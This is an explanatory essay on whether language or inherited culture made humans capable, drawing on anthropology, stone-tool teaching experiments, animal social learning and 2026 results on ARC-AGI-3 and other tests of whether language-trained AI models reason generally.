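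Fedorenko and colleagues favour a form of the cultural version. They think several brain networks grew in parallel during human evolution, which also fits the capacity account that Piantadosi helped to develop. They also think language then transformed human life by letting each generation pass on what it knew, and that our species would probably not have succeeded without it. Evidence from the patients can't show whether this is right, because they had all spent decades learning from other people before they lost their language.

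## Is it language itself or the culture it carries?

Anyone who learns a language also learns a great deal from the people who speak it, so it is hard to tell whether the language or the knowledge makes humans so capable. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich looks at people who had language and normal brains but did not know how to live where they were. He argues that people succeed mainly through know-how inherited from earlier generations, and that individuals can achieve surprisingly little without it, however clever they are.

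In 1845 John Franklin's expedition sailed from England to look for a sea route through the Canadian Arctic. Ice trapped its two ships near King William Island, and all 129 men died. Netsilik Inuit were raising families in the same area. They knew how to catch seals at their breathing holes, build houses from snow and sew warm clothing from caribou skins. When Roald Amundsen's crew spent two winters on the island from 1903, they learned some of these skills from the Inuit and came through both winters well.

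Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in central Australia in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people made flour from nardoo, a fern, and the explorers copied them. But nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and Burke and Wills seem to have left out steps that make it safe. They ate it every day, grew weaker and died. Their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived.

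Ignorance may not explain all of these deaths. Hunting might never have fed a hundred sailors in one place, and Burke and Wills may also have had scurvy. Still, local people lived well in both regions, and the explorers could not quickly reinvent what those people knew, even though they could talk and reason.

Henrich's other main example is bitter cassava, a root that releases cyanide. In the Colombian Amazon, Tukanoan women scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the solid part for two more days before baking it. Boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so a sensible cook who left out the other steps would save a lot of work and notice nothing wrong. But as *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* explains, amounts of cyanide too small to taste can do serious harm over time. The Portuguese took cassava to Africa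 without the Amazonian methods, and some communities there still suffer chronic cyanide poisoning.

With cassava, copying the whole procedure is safer than trying to work out which parts matter. People can even improve things they don't understand. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* cites an experiment in which successive participants made a wheel go faster without learning the physics behind their solutions.

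### Faithful copying and learned ways of thinking

Michael Tomasello compares cumulative culture to a ratchet, which moves forward without slipping back. He thinks humans avoid losing earlier advances because they copy accurately, teach and use language. All three depend on shared attention. Around their first birthday, babies begin to look at an object with an adult and check that the adult is looking at it too. This helps them work out which thing a new word refers to, or what someone is trying to do with a tool.

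Children copy other people's actions very closely. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children how to get a reward out of a transparent box, and included some actions that plainly did nothing. The chimpanzees skipped those actions, while the children copied them. Skipping them was more efficient with the box, but skipping steps that seem useless would be dangerous when preparing cassava, because some of those steps remove cyanide.

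Words can make copying more exact. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* reports that preschool children imitate more faithfully when an adult describes an action as a convention instead of a way to get something done. But children don't always need words, or even a demonstration, since *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information* found that they could copy a design without seeing how anyone made it.

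In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further, arguing that children learn some of their ways of thinking, including imitation, language and the understanding of other minds, from other people. She often compares these skills to reading, which evolution had no time to produce genes for but which becomes fast and automatic with years of teaching. She thinks babies learn to imitate partly because adults imitate them, which lets a baby connect the smile it sees with the movement it feels. In her view, genes supply simpler things, such as a greater interest in faces and a stronger general ability to learn. If she is right, even the skills people use to acquire culture are largely learned.

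There is some evidence that children learn from other people how to imitate and how to work out what others are thinking. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested about a hundred babies repeatedly in their first nine weeks and found no sign that they imitated adults, although other researchers dispute the analysis. Andreas Mayer and Birgit Träuble found that children in Samoa, where people rarely discuss what others are thinking, pass false-belief tests several years later than European children usually do. But an inherited ability might also need conversation to develop, so the delay doesn't prove that children learn the whole skill from others.

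Culture has changed how people teach. According to *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, adults in many hunter-gatherer societies teach by letting children watch, many pastoralists give more explicit instruction, and compulsory schooling followed the Industrial Revolution. People can therefore become better at passing on knowledge without any change in their genes.

### How much a culture can keep

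An illustrative model shows why this matters. Suppose each generation adds c techniques and keeps a fraction f of the old ones. If S is the stock of techniques in one generation, the stock in the next is

S′ = fS + c.

The stock stops growing when the number of techniques people forget, (1 − f)S, equals the number they add. It therefore settles at

S = c/(1 − f).

With one new technique per generation, and starting from nothing, this gives the following results:

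| Fraction kept (f) | Final number of techniques | Generations to get halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 |

The people in all three rows are equally inventive, so a small gain in how well they pass things on can open a hundredfold gap with no change in individual intelligence. But the gap opens slowly. At 25 years per generation, the last group needs about 17,000 years to get halfway.

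Calling the gain "small" is also slightly misleading. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the fraction kept by a tenth, but it cuts the fraction forgotten from 0.1 to 0.01, which may be very hard. Inventing ten times as many techniques would have the same effect on the final stock.

The most important thing the model leaves out is that techniques build on one another. Suppose that every existing technique also leads to an average of 0.02 new ones per generation. A group that keeps 90 per cent of its techniques then settles at 12.5 techniques, hardly more than before. But if it keeps more than 98 per cent, it gains techniques faster than it loses them, and the stock grows without limit. Fidelity could therefore improve gradually for a long time with little effect on the number of techniques, until a slight further improvement started continuous growth.

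Lewis and Laland (2012) simulated a more realistic version in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*. A group starts with two of ten possible basic techniques. At each of 5,000 steps, it invents another basic technique, combines two it already has, modifies one or loses one. Useful techniques are less likely to disappear, and a combination is about as useful as the better of its two parts, plus or minus a random amount.

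The simulations used the rate of loss to represent fidelity, since people who copy accurately keep their techniques for longer. Small reductions in loss were enough to produce cumulative culture, and mattered more than changes in the other three rates. Among the three ways of creating something new, combining techniques contributed most to progress. In the main simulations the four rates had to add up to one, so fewer losses automatically meant more inventions or improvements. But the results were broadly similar when the rates varied independently.

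Both models leave out the effort of learning. If copying accurately were always worthwhile, many more species should do it. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) finds that accurate copying evolves when learning alone is infrequent and takes a lot of effort, and that it persists more easily when the things to learn are simple. Learners also have limited time. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity* points out that when knowledge is passed on poorly, each person has to reinvent much of what others know, which limits how much a culture can contain.

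Language is one of several things that could have raised fidelity, along with patience, close imitation and shared attention. To measure its contribution, researchers have to vary the teaching method and keep everything else the same.

### Teaching people to make stone tools

Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, studied how people teach and learn to make Oldowan stone flakes. To make a flake, a person strikes a lump of flint with a hammerstone, close to the edge and at the right angle. The study arranged 184 students in chains. A trained experimenter taught the first student in each chain, and each student taught the next. Students had five minutes to learn, and then made as many good flakes as they could from one lump of flint.

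There were six chains for each of five methods, and each method allowed everything that the previous one did. These are the estimates for the first learner in a chain:

| What the tutor could do | Usable flakes | Blows that produced a usable flake |
|---|---|---|
| Show finished flakes only | 16 | 3% |
| Make flakes while the learner watched | 18 | 4% |
| Also slow down and adjust the learner's grip | 20 | 6% |
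| Also gesture | 22 | 7% |
| Also speak | 25 | 10% |

Just watching somebody helped learners very little. Teaching helped more, and teaching that included speech helped most. Morgan and colleagues think this is because a rapid blow is hard to follow by eye. A tutor can use a phrase like "platform angle" to draw attention to what matters, and the learner can later use the same phrase to teach somebody else.

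But the benefits soon disappeared, and by the fifth learner every group was doing about equally badly. Tutors said less and made more mistakes, and advice about the angle disappeared faster than advice about the edge. Explaining a skill in words doesn't guarantee that it will be passed on accurately if nobody has time to master it. Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that five minutes is unrealistically short for a skill that takes years to learn, and that with enough practice people might have caught up under all five methods.

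The experiment's implications for early humans are more controversial. Its results improved with each richer form of communication, so Morgan and colleagues argue that a need for stone tools would have favoured better teachers and eventually speakers. They suggest that poor transmission helped to keep Oldowan tools much the same for 700,000 years, and that the makers of the later Acheulean tools could teach and perhaps had a simple protolanguage. To explain why tools took so long to improve if better communication was so useful, they argue that other things, such as the ability to plan, had to improve as well.

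Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018), in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, tested speech without gestures. People taught to make stone tools by speech alone did worse than those taught by gesture alone or by both together. The researchers conclude that speech probably evolved for some reason other than teaching toolmaking. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the speaking tutors in the earlier experiment could also gesture, but it suggests that their students learned much of what they did from the gestures.

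Other comparisons of speech and gesture have produced mixed results. In one that Morgan and colleagues describe, speech made no difference to learners attempting the difficult Levallois technique, but the experimenter judged only whether each person succeeded or failed. In another, both groups made equally good tools, but those taught with speech copied the instructor's technique more closely. In *Teaching to make stone tools*, Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera (2017) compared imitation, gesture and speech in 30 beginners and interpreted their results as support for a link between toolmaking and the origins of language.

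The learners in all these experiments had used language since infancy. Even the silent groups could think in words and were used to interpreting gestures made by people who talk. The experiments show that speech can help modern people teach a craft quickly, but not that toolmaking caused speech to evolve.

### What chimpanzees and bumblebees can learn from others

If cumulative culture explains human success, other animals should have little of it. Tennie, Bandini and colleagues (2020), in *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures*, argue that ape traditions consist largely or entirely of behaviour that each ape could work out for itself. An ape may find the right place or object by watching others, but it doesn't have to copy their technique.

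van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a box, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a spring-loaded drawer, hold it open, drop the ball into a hole and let the drawer close. None of the 66 chimpanzees managed this in three months. The researchers then trained one female in each of the two groups. Over the next two months, 14 others learned to do it, all after seeing it done at least nine times.

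Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with bees in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*. To open a box and reach sugar water, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red one. No untrained bee opened the box, even in a colony that had access to it for 24 days, which is longer than most bumblebees spend foraging in their lives. The researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily putting a reward under the blue tab as well. Yet five of 15 bees learned both steps from a demonstrator without ever getting a reward for the first.

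The debate over whether chimpanzees can learn new skills this way isn't quite over, although the primatologist Frans de Waal told Scientific American that he hoped it "is now over". Three months without success doesn't prove that no chimpanzee could ever have solved the box. The researchers also changed the conditions by moving the box to the fence of the indoor enclosure for the demonstrations. Van Leeuwen and colleagues leave open whether the learners copied the technique itself or picked up simpler clues about where to go and what to use. The bees may have had an even simpler method. All five successful learners had followed demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one movement, so by staying close behind they practically performed the action themselves.

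Researchers have a similar argument about whether wild chimpanzees need to learn nut-cracking from others. When researchers gave nuts and stones to a community that didn't crack nuts, none of the chimpanzees started cracking them. Tennie and Call (2024), in *Refocusing the Debate*, object that the animals showed no interest in eating the nuts. In the puzzle-box experiment, which Josep Call also worked on, the chimpanzees clearly did want the peanuts. But demonstrations don't always work. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make* describes four chimpanzees that failed to learn to make sharp stone flakes after watching people do it.

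Neither of the 2024 experiments produced cumulative culture in the full sense. Humans designed the solution and trained the first animals, and no later animal had to improve on it. Homing pigeons come closer. When researchers repeatedly replaced one bird in a pair with a newcomer, the pairs found increasingly efficient routes home. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reports the same result in simulated navigators with no sophisticated communication or thought. In *Untenable propositions and alternative avenues*, Thornton and Mesoudi therefore reject the claim that cumulative culture is unique to humans.

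Thomas Morgan, who led the stone-tool experiment, now thinks cumulative change and accurate transmission are unlikely to explain human dominance, because other animals have both (Morgan and Feldman, *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, 2024). Humpback whale songs, for example, spread between groups and grow more complex (ASU News, *What makes human culture unique?*, 2024). Morgan and Feldman think human culture stands out because there is no limit to what it can produce. A pigeon can improve its route only until it flies straight home, whereas someone who can make a sharp flake can fix it to a spear, then make a better glue, then sell the glue.

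A pigeon with a perfect memory still wouldn't invent a spear, which seriously challenges the idea that fidelity explains everything. This also gives language a larger role, because sentences can describe an unlimited number of plans, including ones nobody has tried. But an ability to plan long sequences of actions could also have made culture open-ended, and it might have come before language.

### Lost skills in Tasmania

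Aboriginal Tasmanians are the most famous example of people who may have lost skills because their population was too small, even though they had full languages. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, only a few thousand people lived there, and their tools were among the simplest ever recorded. Earlier Tasmanians had made bone tools and eaten fish, but their descendants stopped doing both.

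Henrich proposed in 2004 that the population was too small to maintain difficult skills. In his model, everybody tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a lucky or talented learner occasionally does better. With N learners, average skill changes each generation by about

β(ln N + 0.577) − α,

where α measures how far a typical copy falls short and β how much copies vary. Skill improves only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). For a very difficult skill, with α/β = 9, this takes about 4,550 people. If better teaching reduces the ratio to 7, about 620 are enough. These ratios are only examples, but they show how language could help. By making skills easier to copy, it would let a much smaller population keep them.

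Many archaeologists doubt that this happened in Tasmania. People may have given up fishing because seals and other animals provided more food for the effort, and they may have stopped making bone tools because they no longer needed them. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the evidence from other societies doesn't show a general link between population and technology, and that learners often can't tell who is most skilled or get close enough to copy them. Dwight Read found that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depended on their environment and how often they moved, not on the size of their population.

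The evidence that population size does matter comes mainly from islands and laboratories. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared fishing tools on ten Pacific islands and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools, and more complicated ones. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that laboratory groups also accumulate more improvements when they are larger or partly connected. Population size probably matters in some circumstances, but Tasmania is a weak example because nobody can tell whether people there forgot how to fish or chose to stop.

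The number of people someone can learn from also depends on how a society is organised. *The origins of human cumulative culture* emphasises that hunter-gatherers often live with unrelated people and move between camps. People in a small camp can therefore learn from a much larger network.

### Why more culture favours a bigger brain

Culture may also have changed the brain. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so the benefits of a larger one have to outweigh the extra energy it uses. A brain that can learn 50 useful techniques is mostly wasted in a group that knows only five, but it could save a person's life in a group that knows a hundred. People with larger brains then have more children, the next generation can retain and add more techniques, and a still larger brain becomes worth having.

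This process is hard to start, because a large brain uses a lot of energy even before there is much to learn. In the simulations in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, populations whose animals already learned from one another evolved large brains and cumulative culture under a wide range of conditions once copying fidelity passed about 85 per cent. If animals began by learning mainly on their own, which is more plausible, fidelity had to be nearly perfect. The simulation's assumptions made social learning difficult to evolve, so the real threshold may have been lower. Still, the result suggests why the process could be rare even though many species learn from each other.

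According to *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, brain scans of people learning to make stone tools showed that the training changed connections between parietal and frontal areas, and that people with certain differences in the white matter on the left side of the brain made better Acheulean tools. If some of those differences were heritable, and good toolmakers raised more children, natural selection could have gradually built in some of what people had previously gained only through practice.

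Language could have evolved in the same way. *The origins of language in teaching* suggests that it began as an adaptation to practices people had created themselves, such as using tools and extracting hard-to-reach food. A changing set of practices would favour learned signals over fixed ones, because fixed signals could not change with the practices.

In this account, the biological difference between humans and other apes grew over perhaps two million years, and culture drove much of that growth. But the feedback can't explain the most recent growth in knowledge, since brains had already stopped getting larger by then, perhaps because they use so much energy or because babies with bigger heads are harder to give birth to. Since then, people have divided knowledge among specialists, who can tell each other what they need to know. This has let them accumulate far more knowledge than any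 one brain can hold.

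## Did training on language give machines general ability?

LLMs learn from far more of this accumulated knowledge than any one person could read. Other AI systems learn from pictures, video or games, without any words. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought: The View from LLMs*, treats the development of both kinds as an enormous, unplanned experiment on what language does for a mind. He thinks the result supports Dennett's view.

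Rothschild argues that only systems trained heavily on language can reason well across many domains. He uses "domain" to mean a subject such as number, location or other people's goals, and a general reasoner can draw on several of them in one inference. In August 2024 he asked GPT-4 what would happen to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. It answered that the roll would move towards the low side and might fall off, unless friction or an obstacle stopped it. Answering even this easy question takes some knowledge of tables, paper rolls and gravity. Networks that play Go can't answer such questions, although they beat almost everybody at Go.

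For his purposes, a system reasons if it regularly draws sensible conclusions about new questions, and he doesn't claim that LLMs understand or intend anything. He also accepts that animals and babies reason across domains without words, so language can't be the only route to such reasoning. His claim is about which artificial systems have reasoned this way so far.

### A sentence and a video

Rothschild's explanation is that language leaves out irrelevant detail. The 24 letters in "Your bicycle has been stolen" take up 192 bits at 8 bits each. A 15-second video of the theft, at the quality of a cheap video call, takes about 12 million bits, more than 60,000 times as many. The video also shows what the thief looked like and how he broke the lock, but those details are irrelevant if the owner only needs to know that the bicycle is gone.

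Rothschild thinks language is so useful because it is compact and can also describe almost anything. There is much less to predict in a sentence describing a scene than in the scene itself. Chess notation is compact too, but it can only describe chess.

He acknowledges in a footnote, however, that the number of possibilities doesn't determine how hard prediction is. The difficulty depends on how surprising each new piece of data is. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information. Suppose the next word after "your bicycle has been" is "stolen" one time in four. The word then carries 2 bits of information, although its six letters take up 48 bits. Most of a video is also predictable, because each frame looks nearly the same as the last.

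The comparison is also a little unfair to video, since the sentence only makes sense to a reader who already knows what bicycles and thieves are. Rothschild's argument is more convincing without the numbers. Much of what is hard to predict in a video, such as the movement of leaves behind the bicycle, has no effect on what happens next, so a network that has to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on irrelevant detail.

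### Concepts that come with the vocabulary

Language records which details earlier generations found worth keeping. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten argue that a vocabulary gives a learner thousands of concepts that would be very hard to invent, a point they make about children and number words and also apply to machines. A model can better predict the next word of recipes, love letters and scientific reports if it learns the concepts their writers used and something about how the world they describe works.

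They add that LLMs develop some abilities that theorists thought a learner needed before learning a language. For example, anyone who can understand "Mary loves John" can also understand "John loves Mary". An untrained network lacks this ability and acquires it during training on text.

An LLM learns a language only through what people have said in it, and Rothschild accepts that the benefit comes from the large amounts of information in language, not from language alone. This gives culture much of the credit, so we can't use the success of LLMs to decide between the cognitive-tool and cultural versions of the language explanation.

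### New games without instructions

Rothschild says he would be proved wrong by, for example, a system with no language training that learned new video games about as fast as people do, or one that continued videos in ways that made sense of causes, numbers and people's goals. He also wrote in 2025 that no AI system of any kind could learn a new game as fast as people do.

*ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a good test of game learning. The test consists of 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. In one game, the player has to work out how to turn a bucket and dip it so that the paint reproduces a small target picture.

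Ten members of the public tried each game. The foundation considered a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. Its claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that some people solved each one, not that everyone could solve them all.

An AI system's score for a level is roughly (h/a)², where h is the number of moves a typical successful player takes and a is the number the system takes. ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the human baseline, so any level it finishes earns at least 4 per cent. Later levels count for more, and the first makes up a fifteenth of a game's score. A system that finished only the first level of every game, as slowly as the limit allows, would therefore score about 0.3 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for the best system at launch.

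| System | Reported in 2026 | Standard set-up | Developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | At launch | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By July | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The two columns come from different test set-ups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses old material when a game gets long. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 per cent and Sol's 7.8, which is still a very large improvement.

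OpenAI measured Sol's 38.3 per cent score itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether the standard test was run on Sol without features that Claude models already had, so it's unclear which of the two July systems was better. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted that it is fair to use general settings in a test if they are open to all customers.

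With its memory features, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. Rothschild's statement that no AI system could learn new games at a human rate is therefore out of date, at least for simple games played in turns. But Astra learned from enormous amounts of text, so its success doesn't meet the condition he set for being wrong. If anything, he would have expected the first such system to be trained on language.

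The table is a bigger problem for the view that language is enough. Every system in it, including those that scored below 1 per cent, had learned from vast amounts of text, so something other than exposure to language must account for most of the rise between March and September.

Inherited concepts can even hinder a model. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Both models repeatedly treated new games as versions of Tetris, Breakout or other games from their training data, and wasted moves on the wrong rules. In the paint game, Opus worked out by its sixth move how to turn the container and how to pour, but it never combined the two.

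Astra's notes look more like what Rothschild has in mind. Astra described a grid of 4,096 squares in a private shorthand, with plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Leaving out almost everything on the screen made the problem small enough to plan a solution. But the shorthand is closer to algebra than to English, so the benefit may come from compact symbols in general rather than from language in particular.

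*DiG-bench* (2026) tested this idea by rewriting the logic of five of the games as short strings of text. People had needed fewer moves than the machines in the original set, but not in the text versions. This suggests that much of the difficulty for machines had been in seeing the grid, but the sample is small and some of the puzzles are too spatial to translate exactly. LLMs also have far more practice with text than with grids. ARC Prize, by contrast, thinks perception was never the main obstacle. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a strategy written for certain games, its score on one of them rose from zero to 97 per cent with the same pictures, but the strategy didn't help at all on an unfamiliar game.

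OpenAI's training data is secret, so outsiders can't check how much Astra was trained on similar games. ARC Prize suspects that this kind of training inflated scores on its two earlier tests. A Gemini model used ARC Prize's number codes for the colours in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the codes. ARC Prize also declines to call Astra a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of life.

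### Learning games without language

Before the launch, ARC Prize ran a competition with three hidden games. A small image-processing network won with a score of 12.58 per cent. It was trained by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and keeping those that earn a reward, and it was rewarded for predicting which actions would change the picture. The runner-up was a program that kept a map of the positions it had reached.

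Neither entry learned the way a person does. *ARC-AGI-3* describes both as searching as many actions as possible to try to find a winning combination. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), the time limit allowed up to 96,000 moves per game. In one game, people need fewer than five moves for the first level and about 50 for the sixth. The competition also used different games and scoring from the launch test, so the network's 12.58 per cent doesn't show it was better than the LLMs of the time.

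Google DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, published in 2023, is probably the best counterexample to Rothschild. It was trained on a vast range of simulated 3D tasks, with no ordinary language. On new tasks, it improved over a few attempts about as quickly as people did. But the new tasks came from the same generator as the old ones, with the same kinds of objects and rules, and the agent received its goals in a formal code. Rothschild asks for a broader ability, that of learning almost any existing video game.

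Other systems without language training have the same limitation. In 2025 Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported that one learning method, which builds a model of its surroundings and practises inside it, worked on more than 150 tasks. It even found diamonds in the game Minecraft, but it needed millions of steps there and had to learn each task from scratch. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025) describes a tiny network that solved 45 per cent of the puzzles in the first ARC test, in which the solver must find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The network had trained only on puzzles of this kind and could do nothing else.

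These results weaken Rothschild's case somewhat but don't refute it. A network can learn to pick up new tasks quickly without words if it practises on enough varied tasks. Nobody has spent as much on such systems as on LLMs, so we don't know how general they could become.

### Learning from video

Yang, Walker and colleagues observed in *Position: Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making* (2024) that language models were having a large effect on the world while video generators were still used mostly for entertainment. Text and video were both plentiful online, and both kinds of model learned by predicting what came next. Rothschild's argument is based largely on this difference in results.

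Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, agrees that predicting every pixel of a video is hopeless but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks a network should learn its own abstract description of a scene, without words, and predict how that description will change. Quartz reports that he considers scaling up language models doomed, and that most of the money still goes to it.

In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues, including LeCun, tested the kind of network he recommends. It had learned from ordinary videos, without text, by predicting abstract descriptions of the parts that were hidden from it. The researchers gave it pairs of clips, one of which showed an impossible event, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, and checked which clip fitted its predictions worse. On one standard set of clips, the network identified the impossible one 98 per cent of the time. Networks that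 predicted individual pixels and LLMs that could take video as input did little better than chance.

This result contradicts Rothschild's claim that no network had learned intuitive physics from video alone. It also supports part of his explanation, because the network that predicted an abstract description did far better than those that predicted every pixel. But a network can evidently learn some useful abstractions on its own. The more successful network still did much worse on two other sets of clips and had trouble with interacting objects.

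Meta's next version, V-JEPA 2, learned from more than a million hours of video without text. After training on a further 62 hours of video from robots, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories it had never seen. Meta also published three new tests of physical understanding. People scored between 85 and 95 per cent on them, and the best models, including Meta's own, scored much lower.

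The video systems with the most varied abilities do use text. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, tested the company's video generator Veo 3 on tasks it had not been specifically trained for. Given ten attempts at each small maze, Veo 3 solved 78 per cent by drawing the path, compared with 14 per cent for the previous version. Veo 3 learned from captioned videos and takes written instructions, which an LLM rewrites. The researchers found that an LLM alone could not reliably solve the mazes, so the video model must have contributed something. Genie 3, which generates virtual worlds for AI agents to explore, also takes text prompts.

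LeCun has underestimated what a machine can learn from text. In a 2022 interview he said that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when somebody pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, LLMs were answering this question correctly. His case is stronger for physical skills, because no language-trained system has yet shown that it can do housework reliably in homes it has never seen.

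### Copying people who had already reasoned

In *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025), the roboticist Sergey Levine offers another explanation for the gap between text and video, which he attributes to the data. People had already observed the world, thought about it and written down the results, so an LLM can copy the products of their thinking without learning from experience as they did. Video models used much the same method as LLMs on plenty of data, but didn't come to reason as LLMs do. Levine therefore doubts that the success of next-word prediction shows that the brain uses a similar method. His title compares LLMs to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on the wall of a cave.

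Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten would accept most of this. They say that the intelligence of LLMs depends on the work of countless human minds, but they take this as a reason to credit language, while Levine takes it as a reason to doubt that LLMs learn as people do. Researchers could test whether language's compact format matters more than the reasoning recorded in it by training a model on a huge quantity of plain reports, such as weather logs and descriptions of street scenes, with no explanations or arguments. If compact description is what matters, the model should still become a fairly good general reasoner. If Levine is right, it should be much worse than a model trained on people's reasoning.

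The ARC-AGI-3 results are some evidence that Astra wasn't simply copying solutions, since nobody had published any for the hidden games. But it could still have copied general methods, such as changing one thing at a time, from people who wrote about solving problems.

### More words than anyone could hear

A child in an English-speaking home hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, and many children hear far fewer. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), which is something like 10 trillion words, or about 100,000 times as many as the child hears. If language made humans more intelligent than other apes, it did so with a tiny fraction of the words used to train LLMs.

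Since 2023 the BabyLM challenge, organised by Alex Warstadt and colleagues, has invited researchers to train models on no more than 100 million words. The best entries learn a good deal of grammar, but they reason far less broadly than a commercial LLM. A human amount of language is therefore not enough for these networks to develop broad reasoning, and people must bring something else to it, whether inherited or learned from the senses.

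LeCun often makes the second point with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerves carry some 2 million bytes per second. Then

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes,

which is roughly twice the size of all the text in Llama 3's training data, at about 4 bytes per token. This has the same weakness as Rothschild's sum about the bicycle. Most of what reaches a child's eyes is highly predictable, so the number of bytes says little about how much the child learns from it. People who are blind from birth also reason perfectly well.

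### What scale and rewards added

LLMs became far more capable between 2020 and 2026, though the language in their training data changed little. Developers used larger networks and more computing power, and added long periods of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI attributes Astra to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and fitting the model to people's intentions.

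*ARC-AGI-3* reports that models trained only to predict text, and that answer without first working through the problem, still did poorly on the first ARC puzzles in March 2026. But reasoning models built on the same kind of network did well. The foundation also thinks this reasoning works best in fields where the underlying model has plenty of knowledge and answers can be checked automatically.

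Rewards alone don't produce general ability either. DeepMind's AlphaZero used reinforcement learning, without any text, to play Go, chess and shogi better than any human, but it needed separate training for each game. So far, the widest range of abilities has come from training a network on text first and then with rewards. Language may be an important part of the explanation because text supplies a broad stock of concepts and plans to try, while rewards strengthen the ones that work.

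### Fluency without reasoning?

Neuroscientists were already warning people not to confuse good language with good thinking. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues distinguished formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language to do things in the world. Functional competence includes logic, knowledge of facts, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. They judged LLMs to be close to human level in formal competence but unreliable in functional competence.

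This was a fair description of the models they studied. Rothschild, writing in 2025, also thought LLMs were weak at logic, mathematics and long arguments. The description no longer fits the best models in 2026. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with proving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines.

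Mahowald and colleagues also suggested that predicting words would not be enough for functional competence, and that models would need extra training or separate components. This part of their argument has held up better, since developers did add a lot of extra training. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten reject the distinction between formal and functional competence for LLMs. They accept that a network may use different mechanisms for grammar and for diagnosing a patient, but argue that its ability to diagnose is still not independent of language, because the network learned it from text.

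In a widely read essay for The Verge in November 2025, Benjamin Riley used the neuroscience to argue that there is little reason to expect ever better models of language to match human intelligence. His main premise, quoted in Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'*, is that "human thinking is largely independent of human language". He wrote that a person can still think without language, whereas nothing is left of an LLM once its language is taken away.

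His premise has good support from studies of adults with aphasia, but the conclusion doesn't follow. People can reason without using language, but a machine might still learn to reason by studying what they have written, and it doesn't have to be organised like a brain. *The Larger Language Mistake*, a reply to Riley, similarly argues that language and reasoning can occupy different parts of the brain while text still carries a great deal of information about how people reason.

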